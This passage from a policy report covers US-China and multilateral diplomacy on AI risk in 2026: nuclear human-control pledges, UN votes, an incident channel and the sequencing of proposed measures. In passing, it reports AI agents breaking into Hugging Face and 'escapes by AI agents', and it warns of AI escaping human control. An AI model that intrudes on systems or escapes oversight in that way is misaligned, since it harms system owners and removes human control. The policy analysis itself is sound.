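The United States, Britain and France made their promise together in 2022, and China made a narrower one with the United States in 2024. Russia has joined neither. It opposed similar language in international bodies before Lima and again at the NPT conference. Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, writes that Russia alone opposed the passage on AI in nuclear command in earlier drafts and insisted on wording so hedged that it was meaningless.

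Russia's general position on military AI is that existing international law is sufficient and that any talks belong in the UN group on autonomous weapons in Geneva. That group works by consensus, so Russia can block whatever it dislikes. Russia may also be refusing to promise human control because of Perimeter, a system it inherited from the Soviet Union that was designed to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the country's leaders. People reportedly remain part of the system, but a promise would lead others to ask how much of it is automatic. Russia could also be bargaining, since it has little reason to give Washington something it wants without getting something in return.

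The main gain from a five-power text would be Russia's participation. By Rauf's figures, Russia and the United States hold about 90 percent of the world's nuclear weapons, so a Russian promise would cover far more warheads than the British, French and Chinese promises combined. The false alarm of 1983 also came from Moscow's early-warning system.

The second gain would be a single wording for all five powers, but this carries a risk. Russia would presumably accept the narrower Lima version at most, and the three Western powers might then seem to have retreated from their broader 2022 promise. The five could avoid this by adding a clause saying that the common text does not replace any wider national commitment.

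India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea would remain outside these measures. Including them would require a UN text, and two of the four have voted against the UN texts on military AI.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty conference

Drafts of the final document for the 2026 review conference, held in New York from April 27 to May 22, included language on AI in nuclear command and control. Rauf reports that negotiators removed it from the last version, circulated on the final morning.

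Keeping the passage would have made no difference, because the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that evening that there was no consensus on any document. The main dispute was over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the United States insisted on it, while Iran refused it and wanted the text to condemn the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. This was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed document. The UN's *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* lists AI among the dangers the delegates had faced.

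The AI passage could therefore fail either because Russia objected to it or because states quarrelled about something else. Large meetings that decide by consensus generally have this weakness. Suppose each state has a 95 percent chance of accepting a sentence, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept it is about 90 percent with two states, 77 percent with five, and one in 800 with 130, the number that sent diplomats to New York. In practice, delegations influence one another and can weaken a sentence until everyone accepts it. This happened to much of the draft, which shrank from 13 pages to eight over five versions.

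The next review conference is due in 2031, with a first preparatory meeting in 2028, so anyone who wants a result soon cannot rely on it.

### Votes and summits on military AI

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single country can block its resolutions. But the resolutions do not bind members, and the countries whose conduct matters most can vote against them.

| Subject and date | For–against–abstaining | United States | China |
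|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, First Committee, 2024 | 165–2–6 | For | For |
| Military AI, First Committee, 2025 | 166–5–5 | Against | Did not vote against |
| AI in nuclear command, full Assembly, December 2025 | 118–9–44 | Against | Did not vote against |
| Civilian AI governance, Second Committee, November 2026 | 79–57–47 | Objected to the text | Favors a central UN role |

In 2024, only North Korea and Russia opposed the first resolution on military AI in the UN's First Committee, which handles disarmament, according to the UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. In 2025, the United States, which had supported that resolution, voted against a similar one that asked governments to discuss the subject and scheduled three days of talks for 2026. The American delegation said the resolution could lead to "a global governance regime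 designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", as quoted in Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). This is a strong objection to three days of talks, which suggests that Washington objected more to the forum than to the text.

The vote on nuclear command supports this reading. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems. It also urges nuclear powers to publish policies ruling out systems that start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. The United States voted against the text even though it takes note of the human-control pledge, quotes it and calls for similar declarations.

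According to a UN press release, France, whose own policy the resolution also quotes, was among the nine opponents. Neither country had changed its position on human control. They may have objected to the opening line, which describes the total elimination of nuclear weapons as the only absolute guarantee against their use, or to the word "demands". The resolution also applies to entire communications systems, which are much broader than the decision to launch. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, calls the resolution a cautious step toward reducing risk, limited by rivalry and by the divide between countries with and without nuclear weapons.

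The United States and China have both stopped endorsing the documents produced at the summits on responsible military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea started. Both countries endorsed the first call to action in The Hague in February 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed the final document but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China were not among them.

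China has also stayed out of the US-led political declaration on military AI of 2023. Sandia National Laboratories counted 55 countries that backed it.

Talks on autonomous weapons are the clearest case of dilution. Governments had been discussing the subject in Geneva since 2014, and in November 2026 countries meeting at the UN agreed to continue talking. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition from the United States, Russia and other large arms producers weakened the agreement, which leaves open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

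### Forums for civilian measures

Civilian AI has more forums, and the two governments disagree about most of them.

| Forum | Membership | What it could do for a bilateral measure |
|---|---|---|
| G20 | Both countries, plus Russia and most other large economies | Endorse a short principle at leaders' level |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all UN members | Hear from countries that other initiatives leave out |
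| Network of AI safety institutes | The United States and close partners, without China | Compare testing methods |
| China's World AI Cooperation Organization, Shanghai | China and its partners, without the United States | Offer models and training to developing countries |

The UN has the strongest claim to represent all countries. Its advisory body on AI found that 118 of the 193 member states, mostly in the Global South, had no part in seven major AI governance initiatives (Mills, 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*). China has made the complaint about this exclusion part of its policy. In October 2026, it published a "Xiong'an Vision" in which it calls for UN-centered rules and more cooperation on open-source AI for developing countries.

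Washington has opposed even modest UN bodies. AP (2026) reported that in February 2026 the General Assembly voted overwhelmingly to approve a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI's effects and risks, over strong American objections. The panel assesses evidence and cannot regulate anyone.

The American position became less isolated in November, when the European Union also objected to a resolution affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The vote took place in the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters. Russia drafted the text and kept military AI out of it, and Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported. Kommersant gives 42 abstentions instead of 47, but on either count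 fewer than half of the countries taking part voted yes. The full Assembly is due to consider the text in December.

Russia's sponsorship probably influenced many of these votes. The resolution supports two existing bodies, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI (2026). Western governments could accept those bodies and still refuse to let Moscow take credit for them. A text from another sponsor might have attracted more support, though not from the United States.

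Trump took the same position in Shenzhen on November 19, when he rejected global AI rules in front of the other Asia-Pacific leaders, EconoTimes reports. His objection to global rules does not rule out bilateral agreements between the United States and China.

Britain will soon test how much room the bilateral approach leaves for a larger group. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI could be near a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. His office announced that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

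The compact's four parts have very different prospects. Xi has already endorsed human control of AI several times, and nobody opposes beneficial use. Disclosure overlaps with the incident channel that Washington proposed, but Washington wanted a private line to one government, not a duty to inform twenty. Independent checks come closest to what Trump rejected, and the US government would need new powers to impose them on American companies. Britain also sets a weak example, because Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. If the United States takes part at all, the compact will probably contain a clear sentence on human oversight and vague ones on the other three parts.

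### Which should come first

Sun Chenghao argues for starting with the United States and China because of their capabilities and influence, and because no framework for AI could work without both. Washington and Beijing would encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt the nuclear pledge, and could then take it to the UN together. Sun denies that this amounts to a "G2", a world run by two powers.

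The record strongly supports starting with bilateral agreements. After private negotiations with the United States, China accepted in Lima an idea that it had refused to endorse at a large summit in Seoul two months earlier. Thirteen months after Lima, the General Assembly quoted the pledge to other nuclear powers. The NPT also began bilaterally, when the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva in August 1967. Other countries then negotiated changes, and the treaty opened for signature the following July.

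There is also a reasonable case for the opposite order, because it would give both governments political cover. If a hundred countries endorse a principle first, China can adopt it without seeming to yield to its rival or to break with Russia, a risk Sullivan saw in bilateral nuclear talks. An American president could likewise say he was joining a group rather than conceding to China. Smaller countries would also have some say in the rules, and they have a direct interest in them, as the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal showed.

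Working through wider forums succeeded for a while. Both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration before they had held any bilateral talks on AI. In the UN General Assembly in 2024, China backed an American resolution on safe AI, and the United States then backed a Chinese one on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. Both passed without a vote. The resolutions were general, and neither seems to have made the bilateral talks in Geneva easier, but both sides clearly gained something from working through the UN at that time.

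Since 2025, prior UN approval has given political cover only to Beijing. A US president who warns against global regulation would find it harder to accept a sentence that the UN had already approved, because opponents at home could call it the start of a world regime. Neither country supports or opposes wide forums on principle. Washington rejects global rules on AI but asks for multilateral talks on nuclear arms, while Beijing does the reverse. Each prefers a wide forum on the subject where the other would have more to give up.

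For now, the two governments should agree on a text first and offer it to others soon afterward. While drafting, the United States could consult Britain and France, and China could consult Russia, by showing them drafts without giving any of the three a veto. The case for starting at the UN would be much stronger if the United States returned to its 2024 attitude toward the organization.

### Which measures gain from more signatories

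The nuclear pledge gains most from wider participation, provided that the United States and China do not wait for Russia before improving their own practice. A ban on interfering with nuclear command networks would require the five nuclear powers to agree on which satellites and cables it covers, and each would have to disclose information to four governments instead of one. The understanding about human involvement in major military operations would probably stall, as the autonomous weapons talks have, if it went to a wide forum before the US and Chinese leaders had put it in writing.

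A statement on AI and biological weapons would also benefit from wide support, because nearly every country has already accepted the underlying ban and even a small country can misuse the same software. Almost any forum could agree to reaffirm the ban, but negotiators would find it hard to keep stronger versions that name specific practices and set a deadline for answering questions, because these would run into the old disputes over verification.

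More signatures would add little to an acknowledgment that AI could escape human control. The Bletchley Declaration already provided those, but a firm commitment from Washington is still missing. The Manchester Compact could help in one respect, because a president who had signed it alongside twenty other leaders would attract more attention if he disowned it. Its wording would probably be looser than anything the United States and China could draft alone, because every participant would want to add the risk that concerned it most.

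Exchanges on testing can grow in stages. Reporting formats and methods improve when more laboratories try them, and members of the network of safety institutes have already practiced joint tests. Those members could invite a Chinese institute to repeat one on an open-weight model without admitting China to the network. A country on reasonable terms with both sides, such as Singapore, could host the work. Unpublished weaknesses should stay within small groups, because each new recipient adds a risk of leaks.

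Starting with a wider membership would harm the incident channel most. If every government is to have a private line to every other, two governments need one line, five need ten, and twenty need 190. A central office would reduce the number of lines, but someone would have to run it, and the sender of an alert would no longer control who read it. American officials who hesitate to tell Beijing about a flaw in a leading model would be much more reluctant to tell twenty governments.

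A shared notification form avoids most of these problems. The United States and China could publish the blank form once they have tested it, and other pairs of countries could use it on their own communication lines. Australia or Singapore could then send either government a warning in a format its duty officers already know.

Wide agreements on accidents can come quickly after a disaster. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a convention requiring countries to notify each other of nuclear accidents that could cause harm across borders. Those governments had advantages that AI diplomats lack. For example, an existing agency in Vienna could receive the reports, and detectors in Sweden had picked up the radiation before Moscow admitted the accident.

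## Which proposals have most support, and in what order they could come

Unless there is a shock like Chernobyl, the United States and China will probably take up the proposed AI measures a few at a time, so it matters which have the most support and which come first.

### A count of thirteen proposals

The count below covers thirteen texts from 2024 to 2026, each of which either recommends at least one specific step to the two governments or has both American and Chinese authors. Where an institute published closely related papers, the count includes only the broadest. It therefore includes Godek and Elmgren's paper but not Karson and Koh's plan for an incident channel, which came from the same think tank.

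These rules exclude some prominent texts. In May 2026, an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of Beijing's oldest foreign policy think tanks, warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial trouble, but its only proposal was an effective global framework. The NCUSCR agreement covers the whole digital economy, including semiconductors and mobile networks.

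Eight of the texts are American. Two are articles, Ruhl's on a hotline and Knight and Singer's on testing. The other six are papers from Sandia National Laboratories; MacCarthy and Schonander; the Asia Society; Kelly, Beall and Elmgren; Godek and Elmgren; and the Center for American Progress (CAP), a liberal think tank in Washington. CAP's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is the most ambitious of the eight. It proposes that the two governments discuss slowing the development of the most advanced models.

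Three texts are Chinese, by Xiao, Sun Chenghao, and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University. The newsletter AI Safety in China summarizes the last two in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The two joint texts are the biosecurity statement by NTI and CACDA and the Brookings–Tsinghua exchange on military AI, which counts only where contributors from both countries agree.

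| Measure | Supporters | American (of 8) | Chinese (of 3) | Joint (of 2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular official talks | Sandia, MacCarthy and Schonander, Asia Society, Kelly and co-authors, CAP, Godek and Elmgren, Xiao | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Exchange of testing methods | Knight and Singer, MacCarthy and Schonander, Asia Society, CAP, Xiao, Cai | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Cooperation against criminal and terrorist misuse | MacCarthy and Schonander, Asia Society, Xiao, Sun, Cai, NTI and CACDA | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
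| Incident channel | Ruhl, CAP, Godek and Elmgren, Xiao, Cai | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Human control or other rules for military AI | Sandia, Sun, Cai, Brookings–Tsinghua | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Joint attention to loss of control | Kelly and co-authors, CAP, Sun, Cai | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Shared definitions of risks or incidents | CAP, Godek and Elmgren, Xiao | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Parallel or unilateral steps | MacCarthy and Schonander, CAP | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
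| Promise not to use AI for state biological weapons | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Regular talks, testing and stopping criminals have the most support in the table, and all three Chinese texts support cooperation against misuse. The low Chinese figure for regular talks probably means little, because Sun and Cai wrote in the week of the Beijing summit, when the two leaders agreed to a dialogue anyway. More of the thirteen texts support work on loss of control than support a statement about it, and only CAP asks both presidents to express their concern in a joint text.

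A difference of one or two between measures is not meaningful. Sun has recommended emergency contacts elsewhere, and counting that recommendation would bring the incident channel level with testing. The texts are also not independent. Elmgren helped write two of them. Xiao and Sun work at the same Tsinghua center, and both took part in the exchange with Brookings. A different selection, with more Chinese texts or more by critics of the talks, would give different totals.

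The count also gives a passing recommendation the same weight as a detailed plan, and it treats silence as a lack of support. Most importantly, analysts propose what they think would be useful, and may not know whether a negotiator could get it.

### Comparing official documents and asking negotiators

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, McGlynn, Ding et al., 2025) looks for common ground in more than 40 official AI policy and company governance documents from the two countries, read in their original languages. It compares which risks the documents name and which governance methods they favor, using categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies.

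They found strong or moderate overlap on several subjects, including worries about opaque algorithms and unreliable systems, and the value of consulting many groups. These subjects are less dramatic than the dangers that dominate the thirteen proposals, though MacCarthy and Schonander include reliability failures on their short list. This overlap shows that officials would recognize a topic, but not that they would agree to act on it, since both countries can worry about unreliable software without needing each other's help.

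There are also joint statements on graver risks, but governments wrote few of them. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) collects examples, several from summits and Track 2 dialogues. In one 2024 statement, Chinese and Western scientists warn that "risks from misuse and loss of control could increase greatly" as AI approaches human intelligence.

A small poll comes closer to measuring feasibility. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked thirteen people to rate twelve possible topics from 1 to 5, once for the chance of meaningful progress and once for importance. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and the other six came from Track 2 talks or AI safety work. Some of the topics came from Siddiqui and colleagues.

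Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but they disagreed about whether it was possible. The Track 2 group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. The former officials rated only two topics above 50 percent for feasibility: nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to find and close security holes in open-source software. The second topic hardly appears in the thirteen proposals.

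When Kimmel combined the two ratings, the leading topics were chemical, biological, nuclear and similar threats; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and nuclear risk. The poll is tiny, and Kimmel found the participants through professional contacts and referrals, but it is still useful to compare with the count. People who have negotiated with Beijing put nuclear risk near the top, while only four of the thirteen texts support new work on military AI. One likely reason is that the former officials remember the human-control pledge as something that got done.

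### Eight proposals and five questions

The next table compares the eight proposals on the five questions from the beginning. It has no separate row for taking a measure to wider forums, because that is a way of extending the other proposals.

| Proposal | Do both governments already say it? | Can they keep it without inspection? | Are the agencies ready? | Cost in secrets or capability | Effect in a crisis |
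|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider human-control pledge | Yes for nuclear launch, unclear beyond it | Yes | Yes, the two militaries | Low, but higher for warning systems | Small unless procedures change |
| Incident channel | Yes, in one matching sentence | Mostly | No offices named | Moderate | Potentially large |
| Reporting rules | No | Mostly | No, and many US developers have no duty to report | Moderate | Large, if the channel works |
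| Standing dialogue | Yes, under two names | Yes | Leaders named, staff not | Low | Indirect |
| Exchange between testers | Washington has offered, Beijing has not replied in public | Yes for open-weight models | Poorly matched | Low for methods, high for dangerous tests | Small |
| Biological weapons statement | Yes, in the 1972 treaty | A cheat could sign it | Yes, diplomats | Low for a short text | Very small |
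| Loss-of-control acknowledgment | Xi largely does, Trump does not | Yes | None needed | None | Small |
| Unilateral steps | Not required | Only if the other side can see them | Varies | Each side chooses | Varies |

The measures that are easiest to agree on would help least in an emergency. The incident channel and its reporting rules could help most, but they would require revealing more secrets, and no offices have been named to run them. The table also shows why the number of supporters is a poor guide to feasibility. Six of the thirteen texts back an exchange between testers, yet CAISI and CnAISDA are badly matched. The reporting rules have less support but would make the channel far more useful.

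### Where analysts would start

Most of the proposals begin with easy subjects. MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone red lines and limits on releasing models until exchanges between specialists have rebuilt a minimum of trust. Kimmel wants a working group on one or two subjects that starts with exchanges of information that demand little of either side and moves in stages to real technical and political cooperation. In the Asia Society paper, misuse of AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons comes first, and loss of control joins the agenda only in the most optimistic case.

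Xiao also puts misuse by non-state actors first, but suggests that protecting children, retraining workers and adapting schools may be the least politically sensitive subjects, and so the easiest way to show goodwill. For emergencies, Xiao proposes starting with named contact points in the relevant agencies and developing them into a full crisis mechanism as trust improves.

CAP reverses this order because it thinks time is short. It wanted the Americans to open the September talks with a technical briefing on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and then take questions. At the same session, the two sides would set up a red phone, try to define a "genuine security threat" and plan a working group on slowing development. The presidents' statement would follow. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had recently signed a letter urging Washington to back international efforts on the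 pace of AI development.

CAP's order starts with pace because cooperation on easier subjects may never reach it. But neither government had agreed to discuss pace, and on September 8 Bessent said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Opening with the subject he had just dismissed could have ended the session early.

Analysts also disagree about whether to begin with civilian or military AI. Sandia National Laboratories proposes launching official talks on military AI because they could build on the 2024 pledge. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, written before the Geneva talks, also emphasized military systems and recommended that official and expert talks inform each other. MacCarthy and Schonander limit their proposal to technical risks that civilian specialists can discuss. Zhu (2026), in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*,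 reports that Fred Teng of the America China Public Affairs Institute would work on both together, with common safety standards, emergency channels and human responsibility for life-and-death decisions.

Agreements on civilian subjects can include more participants and involve less secret information, while those on military subjects have a better record, at least on paper, and need less help from private companies. Different agencies would do the work, so the two can proceed separately, and waiting for one before starting the other would waste time.

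### The order that the governments chose

In practice, the leaders agreed in general terms first and left the details for later. In May 2026 they agreed to hold talks but published no agenda. In September they agreed on an incident channel before anyone had defined "incident". In November, according to Bessent, they reached an understanding on military AI before any known meeting between the two countries' model testers.

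The governments' announcement did not follow any of the proposed sequences. Xiao wanted contact points before a formal channel, but the governments announced a channel without naming any contact points. They agreed in principle to one of CAP's five requests for September, the red phone, and partly met another by setting a month for the next exchange. They did not publish a definition of a security threat, a promise to share research on controlling AI, or a joint statement on loss of control.

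Beijing also seems to have abandoned a sequence that its own state television had recommended. Shortly before the September talks, a China Central Television post set out two principles for talks on AI: the two sides should first separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and Washington should show that its rules bind its own companies. CAP reports that many observers took the post as a statement of Chinese conditions. If so, Beijing accepted the channel without waiting for the two sides to define what counts as a security threat.

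Starting with the leaders has advantages, particularly in China. Kyle Chan said at an event covered by China Daily that a "green light from the top" matters even if the early talks achieve little. Kimmel similarly argues that leaders' statements protect the staff who do the practical work.

The danger is that the talks lead to nothing further. The Asia Society warned in July that a leader's endorsement without capable agencies behind it "produces a channel rather than a process", and by early December that fairly described the result. In October, Chan hoped the November meeting would turn the talks into a structured, continuing dialogue and give the two sides a way to communicate about incidents. He considered both feasible, but neither seems to have happened so far.

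The missing definitions are probably the easiest part to supply. Experts from the Tsinghua and Brookings dialogue have already produced three reports on AI terms, according to Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Officials could adapt the reports' definitions in weeks if their leaders told them to.

### What could upset the order

Three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule took effect on November 19, the day of the meeting. It requires licenses for such chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double to a year or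 more if it loses this access entirely.

The rule tested the talks because it came just before them. In September, Xiao had asked both governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions right before a dialogue, because progress would need some mutual confidence. Washington imposed one anyway, but Xi still met Trump and discussed AI. Bessent said competition would not affect the understanding on military AI, AsiaOne reported.

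The result suggests that contact between the leaders can survive a chip dispute. It is much weaker evidence about technical cooperation, which has barely begun. Chinese scientists may find it harder to get permission for joint tests while their companies are losing access to computing power. Ng reports that the summit left AI chips and export controls unresolved. As of December 3, Congress was considering stricter controls in its annual defense bill, according to The Washington Sun.

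Cyberattacks that use Chinese models could make an agreement more or less likely. Both governments have an interest in stopping criminals, so an attack on a hospital might move misuse to the top of the agenda, but it might also lead to US sanctions. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions after Moonshot released Kimi K3, and China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism", according to Xiao. CAP notes that the administration held back from acting against Chinese open-weight models after American technology companies objected. A serious attack could weaken the companies' opposition.

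A crisis over Taiwan would probably stop most of the work at once, and holding the AI talks on a civilian track would give little protection. After Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, Beijing suspended talks on climate change and law enforcement as well as military talks, Kimmel recalls, even though the climate talks had nothing to do with Taiwan.

Turnover among officials is a less visible danger. According to the Asia Society, the Geneva channel and the State Department position that helped run it both ended in the transition from Biden to Trump. The current talks depend heavily on Bessent, who has Trump's confidence but only a small staff for AI. In China, purges have reached people who worked on military technology. In March 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences removed Liu Guozhi, who had led the armed forces' science and technology commission until 2021, from its roster. Officials who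 know that colleagues are disappearing may be reluctant to answer unusual questions from Americans.

Trump and Xi will next meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and trade could take up much of the meeting. AsiaOne reports that they will probably have to settle the planned tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the unfinished tariff deal, the new chip curbs and shifting politics in Washington as threats to the improved relationship. If the leaders discuss AI, they will have to choose between announcing something new and naming people to carry out what they have already announced.

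### The case against small agreements

Some critics believe that easy agreements are worse than none. As Kimmel, who supports the talks, describes their argument, China has little reason to give up anything in direct negotiations, and long negotiations preserve the existing situation, which often suits Beijing. Both governments may also want to talk and do nothing, because talks give them something to announce at a summit and make them look responsible, and a weak understanding can delay binding rules.

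The critics have a good example in the 2015 cyber agreement between Xi and President Barack Obama. Each country promised not to steal trade secrets by computer "with the intent of" helping its own companies. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. It let both leaders claim progress while the underlying dispute continued.

James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, doubts that the two countries are ready for anything like arms control. According to China Daily, he pointed to their different views of the risks and a lack of the necessary data. He would have them discuss standards, principles and guidelines instead. His view partly supports modest agreements, but it also implies that they may not lead to more ambitious ones.

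Critics can also point to the narrowing gap between Chinese and American models. Bloomberg Intelligence found that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals on benchmark scores by about 15 percent early in 2026, 9 percent in May and 3 percent after DeepSeek's September release. If talks delay American action while China catches up, Beijing gains from every extra meeting. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) also say that Trump gained little from the year's three summits while Xi strengthened his position in the world.

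The argument about delay is the weaker part of the case. The two governments have agreed to nothing on AI that limits American companies, and the talks have not stopped Washington from acting against Chinese ones. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Chris McGuire, who wants tougher controls, sees no conflict between those controls and cooperation on safety. Kimmel similarly replies that disputes over exports can stay in the economic talks, and that Washington can prepare its own defenses where agreement is impossible while the two sides still work on dangers that threaten both.

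The charge that easy agreements take the place of useful ones is harder to answer. Supporters can say that no better agreement was available, because Beijing has not offered the openness needed to verify a limit. That is probably true of treaties. It is less true of naming a duty officer or agreeing on a reporting form, which take little effort but which the leaders have put off while making broader announcements. During the Biden administration, Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* similarly warned that talks without common objectives could turn into a "ritual airing of grievances".

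CAP, unlike the hawks, objects that modest steps do too little. Before the September talks, Washington suggested that American and Chinese laboratories police themselves and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. CAP considers this insufficient after the summer's escapes by AI agents, and argues that research on controlling AI needs more time than the race allows. Kimmel's gradual approach depends on having time for each step to build on the last. In July, the Asia Society expected even a layered set of technical channels and narrow confidence-building measures to take at least one to two years. On that schedule, loss of control might not reach the agenda until 2027 or 2028, when models would be several generations newer than the one that prompted the talks.
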